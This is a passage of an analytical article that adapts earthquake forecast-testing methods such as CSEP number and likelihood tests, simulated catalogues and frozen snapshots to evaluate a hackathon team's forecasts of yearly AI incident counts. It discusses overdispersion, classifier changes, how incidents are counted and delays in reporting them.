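The hackathon team's tuned 90% intervals contained all three backtest counts, but even without tuning, intervals with a true coverage of only 70% would do so about one time in three. The team reports that its intervals had an average width of 1.68 relative to the counts. Its interval for 2030, from 1,250 to 2,500, has a width of only about 0.66 times the median forecast. If the two figures use the same measure, the team was more confident about a year five years away than about the next one, although forecasts should become less certain further ahead.

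A forecast's spread is more convincing if it is fixed before the test. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, Alim (2026) forecast weekly earthquake counts in 17 areas of Central Asia, using models fitted only to data through 2023. Between January 2024 and September 2026, there were seven occasions when an area had three or more earthquakes in a week. The expected number under a Poisson version of ETAS was 0.39, and the model failed the test decisively. Adding one dispersion parameter, fitted to the earlier data, raised the expected number to 4.16, and the model passed.

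One of Alim's negative binomial models failed even though it allowed for overdispersion. Its expected count could grow exponentially with its inputs, and a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in January 2024 pushed those inputs far beyond the earlier data. The model forecast 167 times as many earthquakes as occurred. In the hackathon team's model, the expected count also grows exponentially, but with time. If actual counts stopped growing that way, no reasonable allowance for overdispersion would keep its forecasts from failing.

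### Letting the forecaster supply the distribution

So far, the tester has chosen how uncertain someone else's forecast should be. Werner and colleagues did this in Italy but disliked it, because the spread should follow from the forecaster's own ideas about how earthquakes happen. One alternative is to remove the aftershocks and test only the independent earthquakes, but people can identify aftershocks only in retrospect, and different methods identify different ones. Merging copycat scams into single incidents would raise similar disagreements.

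Forecasters would do better to state the probability of every possible count. Nandan and colleagues tested what difference this makes by scoring two versions of a forecast from the same ETAS model. They ran about five million simulations for each test period in California. The first version used the full distribution of simulated counts in each map cell, and the second kept only the average and assumed a Poisson distribution around it. They scored each version by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the observed counts.

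The ETAS model scored better in every test period with its full distribution than with only its averages. With only the averages, it sometimes did no better than a simpler model that assumed Poisson counts from the start, as in 2000, 2001 and 2014. With the full distribution, it always did better than the simpler model. The Poisson rule had favoured models that shared its assumption.

Scoring a distribution by the probability it gave to the outcome also discourages forecasters from making it too wide, because probability spread over more counts leaves less for each. The forecast of 302 shows the trade-off:

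| Spread | Probability of exactly 302 | Probability of exactly 362 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2.3% | 0.008% |
| α = 0.007 | 1.3% | 0.20% |
| α = 0.21 | 0.28% | 0.22% |

The Poisson forecaster does best if the count is exactly 302 and very badly if it is 362. The very wide distribution does slightly better than the moderate one at 362, but its probability at 302 is more than three quarters lower. Over many years, a forecaster who always chose the widest spread would score worse than one who judged the uncertainty correctly.

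Forecasters can supply thousands of simulated catalogues instead of a formula for the distribution. The number test then calculates δ1, the share of simulated catalogues with at least as many events as the real one, and δ2, the share with at most as many. Savran, Werner and colleagues, in *Pseudo-prospective Evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS Forecasts During the 2019 Ridgecrest Sequence*, did this with 100,000 simulated catalogues for each of eleven weeks after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in California. For the first week, the median was 925 aftershocks, and the middle 95% of the catalogues had between 751 and 2,482. The real number was 829, within that range. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 925, the range would have been only about 866 to 985, and the test would have rejected the forecast.

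The simulated range also extends much further above the median than below it, because a large aftershock can add hundreds of events but nothing can remove as many. AI incident counts may be similarly lopsided, since one widely copied scam could add dozens of entries.

Simulations can also include uncertainty about the model. Bayliss, Naylor and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo-prospective testing of 5-year earthquake forecasts for California using inlabru*, made 10,000 catalogues, each with a different plausible set of values for the model's parameters. These forecasts did better in the tests than versions that used a single map of average rates with Poisson limits. Someone forecasting AI incidents could do the same by drawing a growth rate from the plausible range and a level of press attention for the year, simulating the incidents and any imitations, and repeating the process 10,000 times.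 If the hackathon team had published simulated totals for 2025, testers could have used those instead of a Poisson distribution.

Repeated tests would expose a forecaster who always passed by supplying very wide distributions. If the distributions are right, the δ2 scores from many periods should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Savran and colleagues explain that the scores crowd at both ends if the distributions are too narrow, and in the middle if they are too wide. Most scores are high if the forecasts were too low, and low if the forecasts were too high. The Ridgecrest forecasts failed this check because the real counts fell in the lower part of the simulated range too often, even though the forecast for the first week had passed.

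The hackathon team's forecasts, including the three backtests, were too low in all four years from 2022 to 2025. Four forecasts with correct medians would all be too low about one time in sixteen, so four years are not enough to be sure of a bias. If there is one, a larger α would not correct it, because it widens the distribution without moving its centre.

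## Likelihood tests across kinds of harm

The number test compares only total counts, so a forecaster who expected 302 cases of biased hiring software would pass in a year with 302 deepfake scams. The hackathon team divided its totals among seven kinds of harm, and CSEP's likelihood tests can check that division. All the results for AI incidents in this section are new calculations.

### Scoring a forecast bin by bin

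A likelihood test applies the Poisson formula to each bin separately. If a bin has an expected count of λ and ω events occur in it, the logarithm of the probability is −λ + ω ln λ − ln ω!, where ln is the natural logarithm. The standard test treats the bins as independent, so their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add. The sum over all the bins is the joint log-likelihood:

L = Σ (−λ + ω ln λ − ln ω!)

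For 2025, the hackathon team forecast 37 incidents of discrimination and toxic content. If 22 had occurred, the score for that bin would be −37 + 22 × 3.611 − 48.471, or −6.03, which is the logarithm of a probability of 0.24%. A score is never above zero because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The score means little by itself, because with many bins any particular set of counts is improbable, even under a correct forecast. Testers therefore simulate the scores a correct forecast would get. They draw a random count for each bin from its Poisson distribution to make a simulated catalogue, then score it against the forecast as they did the real one. After thousands of repetitions, they calculate γ, the share of simulated catalogues that score no higher than the real one. The test is one-sided, so a forecast fails only if its score is unusually low. Taroni and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.05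 for γ.

### The seven kinds of harm in 2025

The team's seven kinds of harm are the domains of the MIT taxonomy, which the AI Incident Tracker applies to every incident in the AIID. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, malicious actors accounted for 57% of the 2025 incidents. The repository gave that figure when the tracker held about 1,200 incidents, probably before the end of 2025. Applying the same percentage to Stanford HAI's total of 362 gives about 206 incidents attributed to malicious actors.

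The counts for the other six domains in the table are invented. They bring the total to 362 and agree with Booth's report that misinformation and discrimination incidents fell in 2025 while those involving human-computer interaction rose. The team's seven forecasts add up to 299 instead of 302, probably because each is a separate median.

| Kind of harm | Forecast | Count used here | Score | Average score if the forecast were correct |
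|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 37 | 22 (invented) | −6.0 | −3.2 |
| Privacy and security | 30 | 18 (invented) | −5.2 | −3.1 |
| Misinformation | 64 | 35 (invented) | −10.6 | −3.5 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 76 | 206 (57% of 362) | −79.0 | −3.6 |
| Human-computer interaction | 30 | 31 (invented) | −2.7 | −3.1 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 20 | 4 (invented) | −11.2 | −2.9 |
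| AI system safety and failures | 42 | 46 (invented) | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Total | 299 | 362 | −117.6 | −22.7 |

The test doesn't require simulation because there are only seven bins and each contains many incidents. The scores of a correct forecast closely follow a known distribution (a constant minus half a chi-squared variable with seven degrees of freedom), and 5% of them fall below about −26.3. The forecast fails the test because its score is −117.6, far below that threshold.

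The invented counts do not change this result. The malicious domain alone scores −79.0, and since no score can be above zero, the other six domains can only lower the total.

The assumption that 57% holds for the whole year is the weaker one, so the share is worth testing on its own. The forecast had 76 malicious incidents out of 299, or 25%. Even if the published 57% came from only 200 incidents, 114 of them would have been malicious. The forecast implies about 51, with a standard deviation of 6, so it missed by about ten standard deviations.

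The team counted 83 malicious incidents in 2024 and forecast a decline to 76 in 2025. Repeating the 2024 proportions would have given 77 out of 200, which is still too low but much closer. The team also forecast rises in misinformation, from 40 to 64, and in discrimination, from 26 to 37. If Booth is right, both fell.

### How a forecast of too many events can pass

Earthquake forecasts have thousands of bins but only a handful of events, so each event adds the logarithm of a very small number to the score and lowers it. As Werner and colleagues explain, a forecast of too many earthquakes therefore has a low expected score, and the real catalogue, with fewer earthquakes, scores higher. Only low scores count against a forecast, so this one can pass even if it puts the earthquakes in the wrong places.

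In an extreme, invented example, a forecaster divides AI incidents into 1,000 narrow bins. Of these, 500 are kinds of scam, with an expected count of 0.036 each, and 500 are kinds of medical error, with 0.004 each. The forecast totals 18 scams and 2 medical errors. Ten incidents then occur, all medical errors and each in a different bin.

The score is −20 + 10 × ln 0.004, or about −75. If the forecast were correct, its score would average about −91, mainly because there would be twice as many incidents. The forecast therefore passes the likelihood test comfortably, although it got the kinds of harm almost exactly backwards. It fails the number test because the chance of 10 or fewer incidents under the forecast is 1.1%, but that failure doesn't show that the forecaster confused scams with medical errors.

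The conditional likelihood test solves this problem by fixing the total. Testers simulate only catalogues with as many events as occurred, and use the forecast only to assign those events to bins. In the example, each of the 10 incidents has a 10% chance of being a medical error. The average simulated score rises to about −55, well above the real −75, and the chance that all 10 are medical errors is one in ten billion. The forecast would have failed with as few as four medical errors.

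Werner and colleagues found that the choice of test mattered in Italy too. For 1998 to 2002, only one of twelve forecasts failed the original likelihood test, but four failed the conditional one. The forecast that failed the original test, by Nanjo and colleagues, predicted far too few earthquakes but passed the conditional test. MPS04, the reference model for seismic hazard in Italy, was one of the four that failed the conditional test.

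The original test's flaw hardly affects a forecast with seven large bins. If the hackathon team had doubled all its expected counts and the actual counts had matched the original forecast exactly, the score would have been about −111, far below the cut-off of about −29. But bins quickly become sparse as forecasts get more detailed. Dividing about 300 incidents among 24 kinds of harm, 12 months and 5 levels of severity would give 1,440 bins, most of them empty.

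For the 2025 forecast, the conditional test scales up the seven expected counts so that they add to 362. The expected count for the malicious domain, for example, becomes 92. The score improves only from −117.6 to −111.4, still well below the cut-off of about −26.2. The wrong total therefore accounts for about 6 points of the shortfall, and nearly all the rest comes from how the forecast divided incidents among domains. Fixing the total also removes the effect of any change in reporting that raises the counts for every kind of harm in the same proportion.

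### Kind of harm as place, severity as magnitude

CSEP also tests a forecast's locations and magnitudes separately. For the space test, testers add up the forecast counts across magnitude classes in each map cell, scale the forecast to the observed total and score only the locations. For the magnitude test, they add up the counts across map cells in each magnitude class instead. In an AI forecast, the kind of harm could replace location, and severity could replace magnitude. The hackathon team did not forecast severity, so the conditional test on its seven domains is already equivalent to a space test.

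Separate tests help show which part of a forecast is weak. In Italy, the four forecasts that failed the conditional test for 1998 to 2002 also failed the space test, while all twelve passed the magnitude test, so the problem was in the four forecasts' maps of where earthquakes would occur. The magnitude test rarely rejected a forecast, because the forecasts had very similar magnitude distributions. Most seismologists rely on the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each unit increase in magnitude.

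AI forecasters have no such law, so their severity forecasts would probably differ more, and a severity test might reject more of them. But severity is difficult to measure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, rates it separately in 13 categories of harm. Mylius (2025) warns in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that levels in different categories are not equivalent, so a serious financial loss may not be as bad as a physical injury with the same rating. A forecaster would have to specify a category or use the highest rating each incident receives.

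Mylius, who built the classifier, estimated from spot checks that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Such errors do not cancel out when severe incidents are rare. Suppose 10 incidents are truly severe and 60 are one level below, and the classifier rates 10% of each group one level too high and 10% one level too low. If we ignore any class above severe, the severe class loses one incident and gains six, which makes 15 instead of 10. A forecaster who correctly expected 10 would seem to have missed a third of the severe incidents.

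### Events that a forecast rules out

If a forecast's expected count for a bin is zero and an event occurs there, the whole forecast gets a score of minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, however well it did in other bins.

This happened to MPS04, which gave expected counts only for magnitudes up to 6.25 in one part of western Sicily. The Belice earthquake, which killed several hundred people there in January 1968, had a magnitude of 6.39 on the scale used for the test. MPS04 therefore failed the conditional likelihood test for the decade from 1967 to 1976. Werner and colleagues suggest that it failed because its maximum magnitude was too low for the area or because the modellers used the wrong magnitude scale. The earthquake did not make MPS04 fail the space test, because the forecast allowed for smaller earthquakes in that cell.

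In the global experiment that Taroni and colleagues assessed, a programming shortcut in a model called TripleS, which smooths the map of past earthquakes, rounded the expected count in many cells down to zero. Earthquakes then occurred in some of those cells in 2009, 2010 and 2012. So that they could still evaluate the model, the testers replaced each zero with 10⁻³⁰⁰, which meant an earthquake in one of those cells lowered the model's score by 691 points instead of infinitely many.

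The patched TripleS model scored −1,160 in 2009, −2,649 in 2010 and −1,119 in 2012, but only −483 in 2011, when no earthquake struck a zero cell. Those scores suggest that zero cells had one earthquake in 2009, three in 2010 and one in 2012. Without the penalties, the model would have scored about −469 in 2009 and −428 in 2012, which would have moved it from last place to first, since the best rival scores were −508 and −456. A sensible expected count for the missing earthquake might have lowered its score by another 10 points or so in each of those years, but it would still have ranked first.

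A tiny expected count is nearly as bad as zero. Three other Italian forecasts gave about half the map a background value of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁵ earthquakes per cell. Two of them failed the space test for 1998 to 2002 because of one magnitude 5.4 earthquake off Sicily, in a cell with a value of 10⁻⁸. A uniform map would have given that cell about 10⁻³. Seven of the ten earthquakes in those years struck where these forecasts had higher values than a uniform map, but the likelihood gained there did not make up for the loss off Sicily.

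For AI incidents, the equivalent is a new kind of harm. The AI Incident Database's copy of the MIT taxonomy divides seven domains into 23 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Repository now has 24, including multi-agent risks, which are missing from the older copy. A forecast based on the 23 subdomains would have had no bin for a multi-agent incident. A forecast based on the seven domains would have had one, because multi-agent risks belong to the existing domain for AI system safety.

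Taroni and colleagues recommend a minimum expected count above zero for every cell. This would protect an AI forecast against surprises in existing bins, and an additional bin for other harms could cover kinds that nobody has named yet. The expected count in that bin can decide whether the forecast passes. Suppose the seven-domain forecast had an eighth bin with an expected count of 0.01, or one incident a century. A single incident there would lower an otherwise average score by 4.6 points to about −27.3, below the cut-off. With an expected count of 0.1, or one incident a decade, it would lower the score by 2.4 points and the forecast would pass.

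Forecasting too many incidents in the bin for other kinds of harm also lowers the score. If forecasters expect 5 such incidents and none occur, they lose 5 points, slightly more than they would have lost from the once-a-century surprise. Minimum values also add up, so a minimum of 0.01 in each of 1,000 otherwise empty bins adds 10 incidents to the forecast.

An "other" bin is useful only if the classifier can assign incidents to it. The AIID's copy of the MIT labels has an "Other" option for who caused the harm, whether it was intentional and when it arose, but not for the domain. A language model that has to choose one of seven domains will put a new kind of harm in whichever seems closest, so the new harm will not make the forecast fail and people may not notice that it is new. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) classified 6,639 incidents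 under 20 headings, mostly security weaknesses of language models. It avoided this problem by adding an out-of-scope category and treating its use as a correct classification.

### Objections to the likelihood tests

Taroni and colleagues think that testers should use consistency tests only to find out where a model needs work, not to reject it. Their reasons include the tests' sensitivity to a few events and how well an uninformative forecast can do. They included a forecast that spread the previous year's number of large earthquakes evenly over the globe. It failed 5 of its 12 tests in four years, while TripleS failed 9, even after the patch. The uniform forecast failed the space test every year but nearly always passed the number and likelihood tests.

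A vague forecast can pass because the test compares its score with the scores it would typically get if it were correct. A uniform forecast would typically score badly even if correct, so a bad score is no evidence against it. Taroni and colleagues also constructed a forecast in hindsight by halving the true count in every cell. Its average score was −109, better than the uniform forecast's −755, but it failed the number and likelihood tests every year because its total was too low.

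A uniform forecast of AI incidents would fail the likelihood test across the seven domains, because the counts are large and very unequal. In the team's data for 2024, they range from 4 to 83, whereas a uniform forecast would give each domain about 31. With 1,440 bins, a uniform forecast could pass.

Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*. The likelihood tests check two assumptions at once, that the expected counts are right and that the observed counts follow a Poisson distribution with those means. A forecast with correct expected counts can therefore fail because the events cluster.

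Suppose all seven expected counts in the seven-domain forecast were exactly right, but incidents arrived in independent batches of three, which would triple the variance. The forecast would then fail the likelihood test roughly 70% of the time and the conditional test about 65% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Fixing the total, as the conditional test does, helps little because clusters also change how incidents are divided among the bins.

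But clustering on that scale would not explain the error in the forecast of malicious incidents. Even with three times the variance, 114 malicious incidents out of 200 would be nearly six standard deviations above the expected 51.

Simulated catalogues avoid the Poisson assumption. For forecasts that give only expected counts, Brehmer and colleagues suggest grouping bins with similar expected counts and checking whether the average observed count in each group matches. Bins with an expected count of 0.7, for example, should contain 0.7 events on average. Using forecasts for 8,993 map cells in Italy on 5,514 days, they found that several models forecast too many earthquakes in bins with low expected counts and too few in bins with high ones. Seven AI forecasts a year are too few for this check, but monthly forecasts for 24 subdomains would provide 288 a year.

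### When the classifier changes

A seismologist can locate an earthquake from the arrival times of its waves, but the kind of harm in an AI incident has to be judged from news reports. The MIT tracker uses a language model to make this judgment. The original tool, as Mylius described it in April 2025, sent each incident to the latest version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so the classifier could change whenever Anthropic released a new version, even if nobody at the tracker changed anything.

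The company Arcola AI now runs the classification, and more changes are likely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers to find ways to improve the process. A better classifier would be useful for almost every purpose, but not for testing forecasts made with the old one.

The labels seem to have changed already. An earlier version of the tracker put 35% of its roughly 1,217 incidents, or about 426, in the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now gives 26%. If that is a share of the 1,600 incidents mentioned in its *How is AI harming us?*, the number of high-risk incidents has fallen to about 416 even though the database has grown by nearly 400. That seems possible only if the classifier relabeled older incidents or became much stricter with new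 ones.

The Initiative reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, although it says a systematic validation study is unfinished. But accuracy would not be enough to make a test fair, because two equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. One might tend to put doubtful cases under misinformation and the other under malicious use.

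Those two domains are easy to confuse because they differ mainly in intent. In the MIT taxonomy, misinformation includes false information that an AI system spreads inadvertently, and malicious use includes deliberate disinformation campaigns. News reports about a faked video often don't establish who made it or why. If all seven of the hackathon team's expected counts had matched the observed counts exactly, moving about 21 of the 299 incidents (7%) from misinformation to malicious use would have made the forecast fail the conditional test. A more typical catalogue already differs from the forecast by chance, so moving even fewer would be enough.

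This does not affect the number test, because the total stays the same. For the likelihood tests, the rules would have to specify the model version, its instructions and the list of categories. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AIID hosts several taxonomies, some of which classify the harm an incident caused and others why it happened. Testers would also need to be able to run the same classifier at the end of the test. They could keep their own copy of a model with downloadable weights, but a company can withdraw a model it offers only online.

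If the old classifier is no longer available, testers could at least measure how much the result depends on the labels. For the OWASP analysis, three language models classified every incident independently, and the researchers marked the cases on which the models did not agree. Testers could repeat the conditional test of an AI incident forecast using each model's labels. The 2025 forecast would probably fail with all of them, because a very large number of incidents would have to be relabelled to bring the malicious share down from 57% to 25%. A closer forecast might pass with one model's labels and fail with another's, in which case testers could not tell whether the forecaster had the kinds of harm right.

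## What counts as one incident, and when the count is final

The yearly total also depends on human decisions, although changing an incident's label doesn't affect it. Editors decide whether a run of similar failures is one incident or many, and which year a long-lasting harm belongs to. They also keep adding incidents to past years. Researchers can also get different totals from the same database. The hackathon team counted 215 incidents from 2024 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), while Stanford HAI counted 233.

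### What seismologists ask of a catalogue

*A prospective earthquake forecast experiment in the western Pacific* (Eberhard, Zechar and Wiemer, 2012) tested three models' forecasts of how many earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 and above would strike the region in 2009 and 2010. The forecasts and the tests both used the Global Centroid Moment Tensor catalogue. The testers calculated each magnitude with the formula the catalogue's curators recommend and rounded it to the nearest tenth. A different formula or rounding rule would have moved some earthquakes near magnitude 5.8 into or out of the test.

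They also checked whether the catalogue was complete. The Gutenberg–Richter law gives the expected ratio of small earthquakes to large ones, so a shortage of small ones shows the magnitude below which a catalogue misses events. In both years, this catalogue seemed complete above magnitude 5.4, comfortably below the threshold of 5.8.

The participants had agreed at the start to count aftershocks like any other earthquake. Otherwise, they could have argued about it for years. When Eberhard and colleagues tried two standard methods of identifying aftershocks, one classified about 40% of the earthquakes as aftershocks and the other less than 20%.

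Agencies revise their catalogues, so testers need a point after which revisions no longer count. They often wait a fixed time before running the test. Eberhard and colleagues set no waiting period, but they published the exact lists of earthquakes they used, so later revisions cannot change the result. The lists also let readers check the counts. For example, the paper gives 139 earthquakes for 2010 where it describes the region, but 112 in the tests.

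Finally, they allowed for measurement error by repeating the tests on 1,000 altered copies of the catalogue. In each copy, they shifted every earthquake's location and size at random by about as much as the measurements could be wrong. One model had failed the space test for the northwest Pacific in 2010 with a score of 0.038, below the cut-off of 0.05, but its median score on the altered copies was 0.159, which is a pass. The failure still stood because the modellers had agreed to forecast the catalogue as published, including its errors.

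### How an event becomes an AIID entry

The AIID is a single named source, like the earthquake catalogue, but its entries start with reports from the public. An editor assigns each report to a new incident, an existing one or neither. The database had reached 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor's talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

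An incident has to be an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that failed this requirement. One reported that small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Another warned that deepfakes endanger online relationships, but gave no specific case. The editors now file such reports separately as "issues". The decision usually depends on whether somebody alleges that a harm or near harm has happened, so a journalist who finds one victim of a known weakness can turn an issue into an incident.

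Paeth and colleagues describe several kinds of incident that are hard to count even when nobody doubts the harm. Some have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (Incident 101), a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the faulty part of the system. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care. Forecasting yearly counts requires assigning the incident to a single year, and any choice is partly arbitrary.

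Disinformation campaigns are also hard to divide into incidents, partly because the editors can separate the pieces of a campaign only if journalists have described them separately. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own entry (Incident 755), but so does a whole Russian campaign in Latin America that involved many pieces of disinformation (Incident 585).

Repeated failures are even harder to count. Several crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software have their own entries, but Incident 711 covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Counting each of those crashes separately would add more than ten incidents. Popular chatbots could add far more, because even a rare error can affect thousands of users. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues proposed filing a failure as a "variant" of a known incident if it had the same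 causes, similar harms and the same AI system. But news reports often don't make clear whether two failures share a cause, so editors applying this rule could still disagree.

In other cases, the harm spreads across many people and no individual victim stands out. In Incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result. The AIID counts this as one incident, just as it would count a single faked video.

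The number of people harmed can therefore change far more than the number of entries. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the AIID for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of the number of harmful conversations behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries about the general scale of the problem.

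A number test is still possible, because a forecaster can predict the number of entries as long as the editors treat similar cases alike from year to year.

### How the OECD monitor counts

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software for most of this work. The software groups news stories that seem to describe the same event and counts each group as one entry. The monitor also lists hazards, dangers that have not yet caused harm. Stanford HAI's figure of 435 for January 2026 excludes hazards, so it is closer to the AIID's count than the monitor's full total would be. The January figure was also a record, a third above the six-month average of 326.

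Both catalogues are meant to count events, but the software has more trouble recognising when two stories describe the same event. The researchers who searched the AIID for chatbot cases also searched the OECD monitor and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many repeated the same case, reported a lawsuit over it or discussed the problem in general. Removing duplicates and general stories left 1 case for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

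Such entries increased about tenfold in the raw list but tripled in the cleaned one, so whether a forecast was right depends on which list is used to score it. Forecasting the raw count is still legitimate, but the forecast would need a much wider spread than a Poisson distribution allows, because one well-publicised case can produce many entries.

The monitor's data is also harder to save as a fixed copy. The AIID offers its complete database as a dated download, whereas the OECD's website exports at most 100 results at a time. Saving the 435 incidents from January would take five exports, and saving a year of incidents at the recent average would take about 40. Testers would have to make this copy themselves on the agreed day, because they might not be able to recover the same data later.

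### Missing and mistaken entries

No one can check an AI incident catalogue for completeness the way seismologists check theirs, because nobody knows how many minor harms to expect for each serious one. Stanford HAI warns that the AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) says the database probably undercounts incidents, especially in regions with less media coverage. No one knows of a severity level above which the AIID records every incident, so testers cannot simply set a threshold and ignore the cases below it.

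They could, however, borrow the idea of altered catalogues. Suppose a strict review of the 362 incidents for 2025 had a 5% chance of removing each one, as a duplicate or because it belonged to another year. The forecast of 302 passes the Poisson number test if the count is 337 or lower, so the review would have to remove at least 25 incidents. That would happen in about 7% of the altered catalogues. If the chance of removal were 10%, the forecast would pass in about 98% of them. These removal rates are invented, but they show that a modest difference in strictness could reverse the result.

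### Late entries

A yearly total in the AIID never becomes final by itself, because incidents are added late. Stanford HAI reported 362 incidents for 2025 on 13 April 2026, and by the end of July the total for 2025 had reached at least 403. Our World in Data copies Stanford HAI's figures and plans to update them once a year, so its chart keeps showing 362 while the database grows.

Some kinds of incident are reported much sooner than others. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* measured the time from an incident to a report about it. For 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, the mean delay was 170 days. The fitted delay curve has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports must account for most of the mean. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents had a report within four months. Deepfakes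 from before 2019 often took several years to be reported.

Because of these delays, it matters which date is used to count an incident. When the researchers counted autonomous vehicle incidents by the date they happened, the expected number rose by about 44% every 37 months. When they used the report dates, the trend was downward and the counts varied much more. Estimates of the trend or spread from one series would therefore be a poor basis for forecasting the other.

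Dating incidents by when they were added to the database would make an even larger difference. The AIID added 257 incidents from February to July 2026, but only 153 of them happened in 2026. Counting all the new entries would give a total about two-thirds higher than counting only those that happened that year.

### Estimating an incomplete count

Public health agencies often have to estimate the number of recent infections before all the reports have arrived, which is called nowcasting. The basic calculation resembles the hackathon team's adjustment for the unfinished year 2025: divide the number recorded so far by the share usually recorded by that stage. For deepfakes, the researchers corrected the latest four months this way, multiplying the most recent month's count by up to five. A correction that large makes the estimate very unstable, since four recorded incidents would become 20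 and a fifth would raise the estimate to 25.

The usual share is difficult to measure because the only recent incidents on record so far are those that were reported quickly. Researchers who do not allow for this will overestimate how fast the records fill up.

For a test, the delay before an incident enters the database matters more than the delay before a news report. After a journalist publishes a story, somebody still has to submit it and an editor has to accept it. If the deepfake delays applied to the whole database, fewer than 3% of incidents would take longer than four months to appear. But all 41 of the 2025 incidents that the editors added between May and July 2026 were at least four months old, and they made up about 10% of the total by then. Other kinds of incident may take longer than deepfakes to reach the press, but the editors' backlog probably explains part of the difference.

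The hackathon team suggested a better measure based on comparing the weekly copies of the AIID, which go back to March 2021. Researchers could check when each incident first appears in a copy to measure the whole delay from event to entry. McGregor told an audience in May 2026 that nowcasting AI incidents is possible but "super hard".

The quarterly lists of new entries allow a rough version of this calculation for 2025. The AIID held about 82% of the 2025 incidents at the end of January 2026 and about 90% at the end of April, relative to the number it held at the end of July. The exact shares depend on when Stanford HAI made its count, but any date from the end of January to mid-April gives almost the same result.

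Testers can use these shares to scale down the forecast, leaving the observed count unchanged. This works if the full count follows a Poisson distribution and the database records each incident independently with the same probability, because the incomplete count then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a proportionally smaller mean. The hackathon team forecast 438 incidents for 2026. The new calculations below show which counts would pass on three dates, and the last column repeats the earlier rough projection of how the count will grow.

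| Date of the count | Share recorded | Expected count | Totals that would pass | Projected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2027 | 82% | 359 | 322 to 397 | 377 |
| End of April 2027 | 90% | 394 | 356 to 434 | 410 |
| End of July 2027 | 100% | 438 | 397 to 479 | 451 |

With this adjustment, the forecast passes on all three dates, so the result no longer depends on the month in which someone runs the test. Without it, the projected count for January would make the forecast fail for being too high. The passes are only weak evidence that the forecast is right, because the projection assumes the same pattern of late entries as the adjustment does.

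The adjustment is only as accurate as the shares, though, which come from a single year. If the true share at the end of January were 75%, the expected count would be about 329, and a total of 377 would make the forecast fail for being too low. The July figure is not final either, so "100%" means only that the count is as complete as the 2025 count was at the same stage.

### Why 215 and 233 differ

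The hackathon team and Stanford HAI got different totals for 2024, possibly because they used copies of the database from different dates, assigned incidents to years differently or excluded different entries.

The date of the copy does not explain the difference by itself. The 2025 edition of the AI Index had already reported 233 incidents for 2024 seven months before the hackathon team posted its forecast. Because the database keeps growing, a later copy should contain more incidents from 2024. The team would only have got a lower count if it had used quite an old copy or left some incidents out.

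The team's count for 2024 probably left out some incidents. The team matched each incident to its label in the MIT taxonomy, and its counts for the seven kinds of harm add up to exactly its total of 215, so every incident it counted had a label. If the matching dropped incidents without one, the total would be too low. The totals for 2023 also fit this explanation. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reported a 56.4% rise in 2024, which implies 149 incidents in 2023, the same number that the team had. A different dating rule would probably have changed both years, whereas missing labels would mostly affect the latest incidents, which the classifier had had the least time to process. This is an inference that only the team's data and code could confirm.

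The team's forecast of 302 for 2025 was a forecast of its own kind of count, so comparing it with Stanford HAI's 362 may be unfair. The team's total for 2024 was 92.3% of Stanford HAI's. If the same proportion held in 2025, the team's method would have given a count of 334:

362 × 215 / 233 = 334

With 334 incidents, δ1 is about 0.037, above the cut-off of 0.025, so the forecast that clearly failed against 362 now passes.

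The forecast passes only narrowly, however. For it to pass, the team's method must leave out at least 25 of the 362 incidents, and at the assumed proportion it leaves out 28. If the classifier had caught up with its backlog, the method would leave out fewer and the forecast would fail. The forecast would also fail against a later copy of the database, where the same proportion would keep 372 of 403 incidents. So at most, the forecast may have passed on the count as it stood in early 2026.

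Running the team's code on a dated copy of the AIID would replace the assumed proportion with an actual count. But someone would still have to choose which copy to use, and anyone can now work out which copies favour the forecast.

### Rules for a frozen snapshot

A frozen snapshot avoids that problem if the testers choose it before the events happen. For the hackathon team's forecast of 628 incidents in 2027, there is still time to do so before the year begins. The rules could be as follows:

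- The test uses the first weekly copy of the AIID after 31 October 2028. The team's count for 2024 was at most about ten months old when it posted its forecast, so this gives the editors a similar amount of time to add late entries. The testers publish the copy, and later additions and corrections do not count.
- An incident belongs to 2027 if the AIID gives it a date in 2027, even if the harm began earlier or continued afterwards. The date of the news report and the date of entry do not matter. Incidents without a date do not count.
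- Each incident number counts once, however many people the incident harmed. The testers do not merge or split entries, but they may publish a second result without obvious duplicates, as a check.
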